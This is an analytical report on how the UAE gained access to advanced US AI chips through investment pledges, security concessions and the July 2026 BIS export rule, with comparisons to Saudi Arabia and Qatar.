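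Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department said how many chips the UAE would get. The well-known figure of 500,000 a year came from anonymous sources describing a draft. Freifeld, in *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips*, reported that the deal would run at least to 2027 and perhaps to 2030. G42 would get a fifth, or 100,000 chips a year, and American companies building in the UAE would get the rest. Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein (2025), in *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips*, calculated from their sources that G42's share over the life of the deal would equal 1 to 1.5 million H100s, about four times what it could have bought under the Diffusion Rule.

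At one point before the trip, US officials had planned to approve about 100,000 chips a year for the whole country, according to Bloomberg reporting in The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy*. G42's share alone now equalled that total. Some American officials complained that the US had got too little in return for the increase, particularly on China.

Sources have described the matching condition in two ways. According to Freifeld's sources, the draft required G42 to build a similar facility in the United States for each one it built in the UAE. Bloomberg's sources later said that Emirati investment in the United States had to match the value of the chips shipped, dollar for dollar. The amounts are manageable by Emirati standards. The yearly maximum of 500,000 chips would fill roughly a gigawatt of data centre capacity, and Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that a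 gigawatt at Stargate UAE costs $37.9 billion, including buildings. Matching a year's maximum shipments would therefore take at most about $38 billion, a little over a quarter of the $140 billion a year that the UAE had already pledged.

So the condition probably added little to the total investment, but it did add a schedule. A ten-year pledge without named projects leaves the investor free to wait for good opportunities or quietly let the promise lapse. Once the Commerce Department tied chip shipments to investment, it could hold back chips until the UAE named a project and committed the money.

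### Five months of waiting

No licences followed the ceremony. In June 2025, sources told Reuters that American officials had not yet decided on the security conditions or how to enforce them, and had no clear timetable. Two of the sources expected a ban on Chinese technology at the campus and limits on employing Chinese nationals there. The UAE had accepted the principle of American safeguards in May without knowing what they would be.

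By early October, Lutnick was holding back Nvidia's licences until the Emiratis finalised their American investments, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang frustrated by UAE AI chip delay, claims report*. The delay reportedly frustrated Nvidia's chief executive, among others. It may also have had other causes. Security worries about China persisted, and Rachel Ziemba, a risk analyst quoted by Semafor, thought the administration might have too few people working on the matter.

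Still, the order of events suggests that the money mattered. A US official told Bloomberg that the first approvals came after the UAE made concrete plans for a reciprocal amount of investment. The official would not give the value of the chips or the investment, so outsiders cannot check whether the two matched.

These first licences, which became public on 9 October, covered several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American customers and none for G42. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) named Oracle as one of those customers. Microsoft has since disclosed that in September it obtained licences for newer GB300 chips equivalent to another 60,400 A100s, and those licences may belong to the same batch.

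This result was awkward for G42, which had removed its Chinese equipment, barred Chinese nationals from working in its data centres and adopted security measures it called "gold-standard". Semafor observed that these measures already met industry standards, leaving G42 few upgrades to offer. Sheikh Tahnoon and G42's executives had also travelled to Washington repeatedly that year. The Emirati side had supplied the investment plans that secured chips for its American partners.

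G42 was also looking for other sources of computing power. It built capacity in the United States and developed relationships with the chip companies AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm. All three are American, so this reduced G42's reliance on Nvidia but not on BIS. Bloomberg had reported in July that Huawei was offering a few thousand older-generation chips and remote access to better machines in China. The chips could not replace the 100,000 new ones a year that G42 hoped for, and some Trump officials took the small offer as a sign that Huawei could not compete at scale.

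### The first large approval for G42

On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GB300s. Both approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS monitors compliance continuously (US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). The department did not publish the requirements or a delivery date.

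How much of a one-gigawatt site would 35,000 chips fill? The answer depends on how much power each one needs, counting its share of the server, networking and cooling:

share of site = number of chips × power per chip ÷ 1,000,000 kilowatts

The Middle East Institute estimates about 500,000 chips per gigawatt, or 2 kilowatts each. At that rate, 35,000 chips draw 70 megawatts, or 7% of the site's power. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), the same number of chips would fill a 100-megawatt data centre, which implies about 2.9 kilowatts each and 10% of the site's power. The higher figure probably includes more of the cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's estimates support the lower figure for the computers alone. It expects the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE to have the computing capacity of 253,000 H100s. A GB300-class processor performs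 about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100, so matching that capacity would take about 100,000 of them, at 2 kilowatts each.

These figures could double, because Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module that carries two of these processors. The Middle East Institute and Just Security both count 35,000 single chips, which is the natural reading of the announcement. If the Commerce Department meant modules, the approved chips would fill 14–20% of a gigawatt. That would be closer to the 200 megawatts of the campus's first phase, and Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025) reported that the approval covered what G42 needed for that phase. Alternatively, the approval could be for single chips, with chips belonging to American operators filling the rest of the phase.

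On either count, G42 would need many more chips. Peng told Aletihad, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, that after the first 200 megawatts he planned to add 200 to 500 megawatts every quarter. At 2 kilowatts a chip, the campus's operators would together need 100,000 to 250,000 chips a quarter, so the 35,000 approved would last about a month at the slower pace. G42 had hoped to receive 100,000 chips each year, about three times the number approved.

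Approval and delivery were separate matters too. Just Security found that only a "first batch" of unknown size had reached G42 before July 2026.

### A working group, ten months later

In May 2025, Freifeld's sources expected a working group to settle the security requirements and the definition of an advanced AI chip. The US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership working group first met in Washington on 26 March 2026, four months after G42's approval and about four weeks into the war with Iran. According to The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'* (2026), Emirati officials stressed that they wanted to continue the partnership and align more closely with American technology and standards, while preserving the UAE's power to make its own decisions.

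The working group has some value to a buyer because it gives the governments a regular meeting. Before it existed, G42's prospects had depended heavily on personal visits by Sheikh Tahnoon and on the priorities of one commerce secretary. But the group doesn't issue licences, and BIS could still refuse the next application.

| Date | What the Emirati side gave | What it received | How lasting was the permission? |
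|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to February 2024 | G42 dropped Huawei hardware and sold its Chinese holdings, partly to a sister firm | No trade penalties, and a way into American partnerships | No permission yet |
| April 2024 | A board seat, binding security rules and a move to Microsoft's cloud | $1.5 billion, then chips mainly for Microsoft's sites | Licences for set quantities |
| May 2025 | Matching investment, closer security rules and American operators | Support for a 5 GW campus, and a reported 500,000 chips a year | A framework with no licences |
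| September–October 2025 | Concrete plans for investment in the United States | Several billion dollars' worth of chips for American operators | Licences for the operators, none for G42 |
| November 2025 | Security and reporting conditions, with continuous monitoring | Up to 35,000 GB300-class chips for G42 | One set quantity, on conditions |
| March 2026 | A stated intention to align further | A regular channel to Washington | The group cannot grant licences |

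### Did the UAE pay, or was it going there anyway?

The technology news site TNW argues in *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* that each concession secured only a permission that would expire. The argument has considerable merit. Leaving China was supposed to make G42 trustworthy, yet in October 2025 G42 was still waiting for chips while Oracle and Microsoft received theirs for the UAE. The change of administration made things worse because the new officials did not consider the matter settled by promises made to their predecessors. It would also take years to rebuild a data centre around Huawei equipment, whereas BIS can suspend a licence without notice.

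But only the right to buy is temporary. Delivered chips keep working, and Microsoft's investment does not have to be renewed every time a licence runs out. The UAE's later concessions were also for much more computing power. Microsoft's licences under Biden covered the equivalent of 21,500 A100s. A GB300-class processor performs about eight times as many 8-bit operations a second as an A100, so G42's 35,000 would equal roughly 280,000 A100s. That would exceed the Diffusion Rule's entire three-year cap for the UAE, though the rule let specially approved companies go above it.

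G42 and the Emirati government describe the whole process as their own choice. G42 said in 2024 that its strategy since 2022 had been to align fully with its American partners and not engage with Chinese companies (Asharq Al-Awsat's *UAE's G42 to Pare Back China Presence*). When the November 2025 approval came, the UAE's ambassador in Washington presented Emirati investment in American data centres, energy and chip factories as part of a long-term strategy (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*). Both had an obvious interest in not appearing to have given way.

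This is more believable for some concessions than for others. It is quite believable for the American investments, because Abu Dhabi's funds look for returns all over the world, the United States has most of the world's AI capacity, and an investor in a data centre gets an asset in exchange for its money. The matching rule reduced the UAE's freedom over timing, and perhaps its bargaining power with the American companies it was investing in, because they knew it needed to sign. It would be wrong to count the full $1.4 trillion, or even the matching part of it, as a payment for chips.

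The claim is weaker for the break with China. In December 2023, more than a year after the supposed change of strategy, G42 still held ByteDance shares and was only starting to phase out Huawei. Peng gave the Financial Times a commercial reason, that the Chinese companies were "not leaders in this domain", but he also said that G42 had to choose. By then, G42 had reached its understanding with BIS under threat of punishment.

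During Trump's first term, Washington objected to Huawei equipment in Gulf mobile networks, but the UAE went ahead with it. Huawei's 5G equipment was good and plentiful, so the UAE could refuse the Americans and still have a modern network. In 2023, no Chinese supplier could offer G42 an equivalent to Nvidia's chips. The Americans asked for much the same thing both times and succeeded when the UAE had no good substitute, which fits Hirschman's reasoning. The comparison is imperfect, because the UAE's relations with the US and China had changed in the meantime and G42 is one company.

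American control over the campus is the concession the UAE is least likely to have chosen on its own. The UAE says it wants sovereignty over the whole AI chain, yet under the reported plan four-fifths of the chips would go to American companies. G42 is funding and building the site and would gain income, expertise and a local source of computing, but it would own far less of the computing power than the size of the campus suggests. G42 might have invited OpenAI and the large cloud companies anyway, because they bring customers it could not easily attract alone, but it probably would not have given them so large a share.

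The UAE's gains from a deal do not show that it acted freely. Like Richland in the invented example, it was better off giving way than refusing in 2023 and 2025, but the United States decided what each next step would require. On balance, the account of repeated concessions is right about the chips that G42 wanted for itself, and the Emirati account is right about most of the money.

The gains also look smaller when measured by chips delivered. The number of chips under discussion for the UAE rose enormously between January and May 2025, but by March 2026 G42 had approval for 35,000 and had received only some of them. By then G42 had done most of what it had agreed to do. The Chinese hardware was gone, Microsoft was on the board, and investment plans were in place.

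Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, entities associated with Sheikh Tahnoon reportedly agreed to pay half a billion dollars for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company belonging largely to the Trump family. No official account of the bargain mentions this purchase. *American National Security for Sale*, a report by the Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, lists ten later decisions that benefited the UAE, including the May 2025 chip plan and the November approval, and raises the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. The timing alone cannot show that the purchase influenced the decisions, and Humain was approved for the same number of chips on the same day in November. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, rejected the suggestion at a congressional hearing in February 2026, saying that the United States wanted to export AI chips anyway. According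 to TNW, there has been no finding of improper conduct. If the purchase did influence the decisions, it was a concession that the United States could not openly ask of other buyers.

At the same hearing, Helberg said that G42, which had already removed all its Huawei equipment, had most recently agreed to build a system that would let American officials check who was using its data centres.

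## What did the July 2026 rule give the UAE, and on what terms?

Until July 2026, G42 could buy AI chips only under licences that set a quantity and conditions. On 10 July BIS removed that requirement for G42, the Emirati government and eight large American companies. Other buyers in the UAE still need a licence, and G42's exemption ends on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it. BIS also wrote that G42 would have to apply again if it had not become a "U.S. company" by then, but did not explain what would count as one.

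The rule gives the approved buyers far more than any earlier licence did. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 up to 35,000 chips. Now there is no publicly stated limit, according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). Just Security reports that the security conditions on earlier shipments no longer apply.

### A better Country Group, except for chips

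The rule, published in the Federal Register on 14 July, moves the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, which also includes India, South Korea and many European countries. The UAE is the first Arab country in that group, according to *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026).

Many of the benefits have little to do with AI. The EAR contain licence exceptions, which let exporters ship certain goods without a licence if they meet set conditions. Since July, for example, an American company has been able to use the exception for temporary exports to show a drone subject to missile-technology controls at an Emirati trade fair. The UAE government and some approved companies can also use an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which covers some military goods, satellites, and equipment for oil production, desalination and civil nuclear power. Latham & Watkins add that the change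 spares some investment deals a compulsory filing with the US committee that screens foreign investment.

The move to A:5 could have ended the licence requirement for AI chips too, because that requirement had applied to the UAE only as a member of D:4. Any Emirati company without a Chinese parent could then have bought Nvidia servers without a licence, but BIS added a special provision. It keeps the requirement for AI chips going "to or within the UAE", unless the ultimate consignee (the party that finally receives the goods) and all the end users are on a new list, Supplement No. 8. It also keeps the requirement for a less powerful category of chips. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* explains that BIS thus preserved "the same licence requirement" that had applied under D:4.

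So the UAE is in A:5 without the privilege that matters most to its AI companies. An Emirati bank needs a licence to import a rack of Blackwell servers, while a Polish bank does not. BIS also limited STA, which is typically available to A:5 countries but in the UAE only to recipients on the list, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*.

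BIS expected the rule to eliminate about 50 licence applications a year, for all kinds of goods, and to save exporters 25 hours of form-filling worth $950. Those figures badly understate the rule's value to G42, because the burden of getting its licences had mainly been the delays and the concessions it made.

### Who is on the list

Supplement No. 8 has three classes of approved recipients. The table adds MGX, which BIS treated separately, and everyone else.

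| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence? | Other goods under STA? | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX | No, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | No | Not applicable |
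| State-owned companies and all other buyers | No | No | Not applicable |

The approval for government agencies sets no limit on how many Nvidia chips a ministry can buy, but it does not cover state-owned corporations or the agencies' contractors and grantees. Even a company that the government owns outright has to apply for approval. This exclusion matters a great deal in Abu Dhabi, where the state pursues much of its AI programme through companies.

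The eight American companies have the widest approval of any commercial buyers. BIS said STA would let them import security equipment, such as thermal cameras, for their data centres. G42, which is building the campus where several of them may operate, does not have that right, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026).

In one sentence of the rule's introduction, BIS states that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving the fund MGX for semiconductors and servers going to the UAE. The statement is not in the regulation itself, so MGX still needs licences and BIS could change its mind without amending anything. Latham & Watkins take it as a sign that BIS may favour other Emirati companies informally, without listing them. The statement also drew immediate political attention, because MGX had used a digital currency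 issued by the Trump family's World Liberty Financial for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren called on Lutnick to testify about the rule.

Any other company in the UAE can ask BIS to add it to the list. The Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. BIS then has five days to tell the company and, if the Secretary approves, begins the process of adding it. This is quicker than the 90 days BIS may take over an ordinary licence, and one approval covers every later shipment.

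The Commerce Secretary must decide by the deadline but does not have to approve. BIS will consider American national security and foreign policy, along with the company's compliance record. It has not specified what an applicant should submit, and Latham & Watkins call the details of the process "thin". The consultation leaves out the Departments of Defense and Energy, which can object to ordinary licences. Their exclusion could help an applicant with friends in the White House, but it could also make it easier for the next administration to question an approval.

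### Two buyers of the same servers

Suppose two buyers in Abu Dhabi each want the earlier order of 100 servers, with eight Blackwell chips per server, in December 2026. One is an emirate-owned hospital group that would use the servers to analyse scans in its own data centre. The other is Microsoft's local subsidiary.

The hospital group is a state-owned corporation, so the approval for government agencies does not cover it. Its supplier has to apply for a licence in the usual way, or the group can ask to join the list. Having the health ministry take delivery would not help, because the group would still be an end user and BIS requires all end users to be on the list. An exporter could easily mistake the group for part of the government and assume that no licence is needed. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* warns exporters to check whether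 a shipment to the UAE is licence-free.

Microsoft's subsidiary needs no licence if it will both receive and use the servers, because Microsoft is on the list and its approval automatically extends to its subsidiaries. The supplier still has to check for prohibited uses and restricted parties, because the rule leaves those controls in place, but it can ship as soon as it has the servers. If Microsoft later sold them to the hospital, that transfer inside the UAE would need a licence.

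The hospital could instead start work at once by renting computing from Microsoft, since the July rule does not restrict whom an approved company may serve over the internet. At $3 an hour for each chip, renting 800 chips for 90 days, the length of a full licence review, would cost about $5.2 million. The hospital would then depend on Microsoft as well as on Washington.

Many Emirati companies will probably make the same choice, since it lets them avoid an application with an uncertain result. The rule therefore gives the approved companies, most of them American, an advantage in renting out computing power. G42 shares this advantage for now.

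### What happens on 6 April 2027?

The approval for G42 and Core42 expires automatically on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS issues a later notice. BIS set this date in a note to the list and had not changed it by 26 August 2026, when CustomsMobile (2026), a site that reproduces American trade regulations, last checked the text. Two law firms give different dates. Skadden gives 10 April 2027, which is 270 days after the rule's formal publication. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) contains a slip that, read literally, would put the expiry at the start of 2028.

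The condition about ownership is in the introduction to the rule, not in that note. BIS wrote that if the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies on or before April 6, 2027", they would have to use the 30-day route to keep their approval. BIS did not define "U.S. companies" anywhere in the rule. For the eight companies with no end date, it used a different term, "U.S.-headquartered".

The phrase could mean at least three things, which would require very different concessions from Abu Dhabi. If it means incorporated in the United States, G42 could set up an American holding company and keep its present shareholders. If it means headquartered there, G42 would have to move its management. If it means majority-owned by Americans, the Emirati shareholders would have to give up most of the company. According to Just Security, Emirati officials promised the third, saying that G42 would "become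 a U.S. company, mostly owned by U.S. investors". BIS's other rules also suggest this reading, since for Chinese companies it looks past local subsidiaries to the ultimate parent. By that standard, an American shell company with an Emirati parent would not be enough.

The introduction and the note also differ on what would happen if, say, G42 sold 51% of its shares to Americans in March. The introduction implies that G42 need not apply again, but under the note its approval still expires on 6 April unless BIS issues a notice. BIS would presumably issue one, since it asked for the change, but G42 would have to complete an irreversible sale before it had the permission the sale was meant to secure. A careful seller would ask for BIS's agreement in writing first, which would give BIS a chance to set further terms.

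If G42 stays Emirati, the rule does not ban it from buying chips. It can apply to stay on the list, but would need to apply by about 2 March to allow for the 30-day decision and the five-day notice. It could also go back to buying under individual licences. But the rule does not exempt orders that have not yet been delivered. Chips that G42 orders in March for delivery in May would need a new permission, so it has a strong incentive to take delivery of as many as possible before April. Chip shortages and unfinished buildings limit how many it can take.

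If the approval lapsed, the eight American companies would keep their own approvals and could still receive chips for their parts of the Abu Dhabi campus. G42, which is building the campus, would have to wait for a licence for its own chips.

### The search for American owners

Reports of a possible share sale began within days of the rule. On 15 July, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors. On 3 September, Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that G42 was in exploratory talks with potential investors to raise billions of dollars.

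A day later, Bloomberg's sources said that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, as TNW recounts. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. G42 had made no final decision, and its representative told Bloomberg that it did not comment on confidential discussions. By early December, with four months left, G42 had announced neither a sale nor a new structure.

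G42 already has American shareholders, including Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, alongside Abu Dhabi's Mubadala. Raising new money could increase the American share, but an invented example shows how much it would take to reach a majority. Suppose G42 is worth $20 billion and Americans own 20% of it, or $4 billion. If the company issues new shares to American investors, they must put in more than $12 billion before Americans own over half:

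(4 + 12) ÷ (20 + 12) = 50%

A smaller sum would leave Emirati shareholders in the majority unless they also sold some of their own shares. If BIS means majority ownership, G42 could therefore raise several billion dollars and still fail the test.

The deadline also complicates the fundraising. An investor who joined in September 2026 could count on only seven months of licence-free chips for a campus that will take years to build and pay for itself. Developers raised money for Gulf data centres when every chip needed a licence, so TNW probably goes too far in arguing that no operator can finance a project of several gigawatts on access it has to keep earning. But investors are likely to want a lower price or protection in case BIS refuses, and American buyers know that G42 needs them by April.

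### Free access, or control through ownership?

The rule's critics think Washington gave away too much. Chris McGuire, who led chip export policy in the Biden White House, wrote that it would worsen the chip shortage and slow American AI development, according to Il Foglio. He expected the UAE to become the first real competitor to the United States in computing and "a back door for China". The Abu Dhabi campus could eventually hold 2.5 million processors. Il Foglio also cites a Financial Times report about G42. According to that report, American intelligence assessed in 2022 that G42 had passed technology to Huawei, and that China later used it to improve its air-to-air missiles. G42 called the allegation "false and defamatory".

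Just Security likewise concludes that the United States gave up control over computing power and got little visible benefit in return. It points out that limits on Chinese customers' remote use of Emirati data centres had been conditions of individual licences, so they ended when the licences did.

Responding to critics, Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary "inaccurate", and the company maintained that the UAE's higher status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Core42 has an interest in that conclusion, but the argument has some merit. BIS will consider compliance records when deciding which companies stay on the list, so G42 and Core42 have good reason to avoid any scandal before April. The monitoring that G42 had already accepted should also help. Both are weaker protections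 than licence conditions, because they depend on G42 still wanting something from Washington.

BIS's November rule on remote access has since closed part of the gap that Just Security identified. G42 now needs a licence to start serving Chinese companies on a large scale, though a smaller Chinese customer could still rent from it without one.

TNW argues that the July rule shifts the basis of export control from where chips go to who owns the company that holds them, a very different reading from that of the rule's American critics. The list partly supports this. American companies have approval without an end date, while the two Emirati companies have nine months' approval and have been told to become American or apply again.

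Ownership does not explain the whole list, which also includes the Emirati government. The government has the same open-ended access as Microsoft, for its armed forces as well as its civilian agencies. An Emirati ministry could build its own large computing centre and fill it with Nvidia's best chips without a licence, which no Saudi or Qatari ministry can do. It would have to run the centre itself or hire an approved company, because its contractors are not covered. This makes the state more independent without requiring Abu Dhabi to sell anything. Emirati companies can also ask to join the list while remaining Emirati, but BIS may refuse.

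BIS created the list without advance notice and can shorten it without notice too, so TNW also overstates the case in writing that American ownership "converts a licence into a property right". An American-owned G42 would be safer mainly because cutting it off would hurt American shareholders, who could complain to Congress.

The rule gives the UAE the freest access to AI chips in the Gulf, but the Emirati state got more lasting terms than the country's AI industry. G42 can now either ask BIS for another approval or sell control to people BIS already trusts. A sale might well secure the company's chips for years, but it would do less for the UAE's independence, because Abu Dhabi would no longer control the company that received them.

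## Why has the UAE obtained better terms than Saudi Arabia and Qatar?

In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 chips each for the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain, on the same day and with the same published conditions. Eight months later BIS exempted the UAE's main buyers from licences, while buyers in Saudi Arabia and Qatar still needed them. All three countries had promised to invest enormous sums in the United States, so investment promises alone cannot explain the difference.

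### What Saudi Arabia has

The November approval covered about 6% of the 600,000 chips that Humain had hoped for over three years, a figure it once gave in a press release, according to Just Security. The approval came while the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, was visiting Washington. Carrington reports in *US approves Blackwells for G42, HUMAIN; US-Saudi summit news* that the two governments also signed an AI partnership, which linked easier export conditions for chips to new Saudi investment. The UAE had accepted a similar link six months earlier.

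Delivery was quick. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, announced the first shipment on 29 December, 40 days after the approval, according to Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025).

Any later licences are harder to trace because neither Humain nor BIS has published a running total. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that Humain was serving customers from systems built on AMD's MI355X chips by the end of August 2026. Those chips also need a licence, and may have come out of the November allowance, which Commerce expressed as the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia chips. Humain's October plan with Nvidia probably exceeds that allowance, since its 84 megawatts would hold about 42,000 chips at 2 kilowatts each. If so, Humain or its unnamed American customer must have further licences or be counting on getting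 them.

American companies are involved in most of the large Saudi projects. Humain's joint venture with AMD and the network equipment maker Cisco is to start with a 100-megawatt data centre, and Humain plans a 500-megawatt one with xAI, according to The American Bazaar. Amazon's cloud business was due to open its Saudi data centres in 2026 (Combs, 2026, *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*). But none of these companies has the blanket permission in Saudi Arabia that Amazon and xAI have in the UAE.

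### Qatar's late but large allocation

Qatar had no approval in November 2025, but it had no national AI company to receive one until its sovereign wealth fund launched Qai the following month. On 12 January 2026 Qatar joined Pax Silica, an American programme to secure AI and chip supply chains, as Middle East Eye's *Qatar joins US 'Pax Silica' as it races to catch up* (2026) reported.

Ten months later, on 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.) Qai may receive up to 100,000 of them, and American-operated data centres in Qatar may receive the other 200,000. The deal sets security requirements for physical and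 remote access and requires operators to check who their customers are. BIS will monitor compliance.

Data-centre capacity may constrain Qatar before export licences do. At 2 kilowatts each, 300,000 chips would draw about 600 megawatts. An analyst quoted by GDN Online in December 2025 thought that even 500 megawatts by 2029 would be a good result for Qatar. The country then had five data centres, compared with 35 in the UAE and 20 in Saudi Arabia.

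| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money promised | $1.4 trillion of investment over ten years | $600 billion of investment, later almost $1 trillion | An "economic partnership" of at least $1.2 trillion |
| National AI company | G42 needs no licence until 6 April 2027 | Humain may buy up to 35,000 chips; no later total published | Qai may buy up to 100,000 chips through 2028 |
| American operators | Eight companies need no licence, with no end date | Licences case by case | Up to 200,000 chips through 2028 |
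| Government ministries | No licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Country Group | A:5, with special rules for AI chips | D:4 | D:4 |

The UAE has the best legal status, but G42's advantage over Qai is less secure than it looks. If BIS let G42's approval lapse in April, Qai would have a promise of chips for the next 20 months, while G42 would have to apply again. Qai's position is also insecure, because Commerce has agreed to authorise the exports but has not yet done so, and Qatar remains in a group whose buyers need licences.

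### Did the biggest investor get the most?

The number of chips each country got was not proportional to its pledge. According to the White House, Saudi Arabia promised $600 billion in May 2025 and raised that to almost $1 trillion in November. That was still the smallest of the three pledges, yet Saudi Arabia's Humain got as many chips as the UAE's G42. Qatar, which had pledged more than Saudi Arabia, got none that month. The comparison with Qatar is weaker because it lacked a national AI company, but Saudi Arabia and the UAE each had one.

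The pledges are also measured differently. Qatar's figure is the value of an economic partnership that includes more than direct investment. In the July 2026 rule, published in the Federal Register, BIS described the UAE as a source of foreign direct investment "valued at over $1 trillion". The White House had put the UAE's direct investment in the United States at $35 billion in 2023. BIS seems to have counted money the UAE had promised as money already invested.

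A country can also get chips without a pledge. Polish companies need no licence for AI chips, although Poland has made no trillion-dollar pledge to the United States. Poland is a US military ally through NATO, as are many of the other countries in Group A:5.

Money still matters. In 2025 Commerce held back licences until the UAE named specific investments, and it made a similar bargain with Saudi Arabia. All three states made large pledges, so comparing them cannot show what would have happened to one that refused. Most likely, a Gulf state has to offer investment to be considered at all, but a larger offer does not by itself get it more chips or a better legal status.

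### Did leaving China earn the better terms?

G42 gave up more than Humain did, but in November 2025 the two companies received the same allowance of chips. G42 removed Huawei equipment from working data centres and sold its Chinese shareholdings. Humain, which started in May 2025, had much less to undo. It did promise to divest from China to win American trust and investment, according to the American Security Project's *The United States' Precarious AI Strategy in the Middle East*.

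G42 had sold its Chinese holdings by February 2024, 29 months before the July 2026 rule, and Just Security found no visible new Emirati concession on China or Russia that month. A new break with China therefore does not explain why the UAE's terms improved then.

Washington may still treat distance from China as a minimum requirement. It seems to apply this to the company receiving the chips rather than to the whole country, since Huawei was still doing business in the UAE in mid-2025. Both G42 and Humain agreed to keep away from Chinese technology, so neither tested whether a company that kept its Chinese suppliers could still get chips.

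### The war with Iran

The UAE pulled ahead of Saudi Arabia between November 2025 and July 2026, so those eight months are the best place to look for a cause. The largest event of that period was the war with Iran, which the American military calls Operation Epic Fury. In its July rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that the UAE had "played a key role advancing U.S. interests" in the operation. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (BIS, 2026) announced the upgrade "in recognition of" that support and of the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner.

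BIS did not describe what the UAE had done. Squire Patton Boggs cautions that the stated reasons are the agency's own account of why it acted. Officials also had an incentive to cite the war first, because rewarding a wartime partner is easier to defend in Congress than rewarding a rich investor.

Other reporting supports at least this order of events. Emirati officials had sought easier access for years and went directly to the White House after the war began, according to Wall Street Journal reporting in The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*. They cited India, which became a major defence partner in 2016 and then gained better trade terms. BIS moved India into Group A:5 in 2018.

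The UAE had received the same title in September 2024, but its Country Group did not change for the next 22 months. The war gave Emirati officials a reason to ask again and Washington a reason to agree.

India's case is also evidence against the war explanation, because India reached Group A:5 without helping the United States in a war. Israel fought Iran alongside the United States, yet neither Israel nor Saudi Arabia has the UAE's new status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). Military help therefore does not automatically lead to Group A:5. However, Israel had less to gain from joining that group, because it belongs to Group A:6, which BIS had already exempted from the licence requirement for AI chips. Nvidia's partners plan to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030, according to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get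 Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026).

Besides the war, those eight months also brought a reported promise from Emirati officials that G42 would become a mostly American-owned company. Humain could not easily match that, since the Public Investment Fund and Aramco own all of it. The ownership promise can explain why G42 got an exemption in the July rule, and why the exemption ends in nine months if BIS does nothing. It cannot explain why BIS let the Emirati armed forces get chips without a licence and gave them easier access to military goods, with no end date. The defence relationship explains those terms much better.

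### The World Liberty Financial allegations

Some members of Congress suspect a private motive, because Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42 and MGX, reportedly backed the January 2025 purchase of 49% of the Trump family's World Liberty Financial. The Democratic minority on the Senate Banking Committee compiled press reports about what followed. At least $187 million of the half-billion-dollar price reportedly went to Trump family entities up front. At least $31 million went to the family of Steve Witkoff, a co-founder of the company and the president's Middle East envoy. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel, Martin Edelman, then joined World Liberty's board.

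World Liberty also stood to earn from MGX's $2 billion investment in Binance, announced in May 2025, because MGX paid in USD1, a World Liberty token meant to stay worth one dollar. The issuer of such a token can invest the dollars it receives and keep the interest. Bloomberg calculated that a 4% return on $2 billion would bring in $80 million a year, with the Trump family entitled to about $30 million. The income lasts only while somebody holds the tokens, and Binance still held more than $2 billion of them in July 2025.

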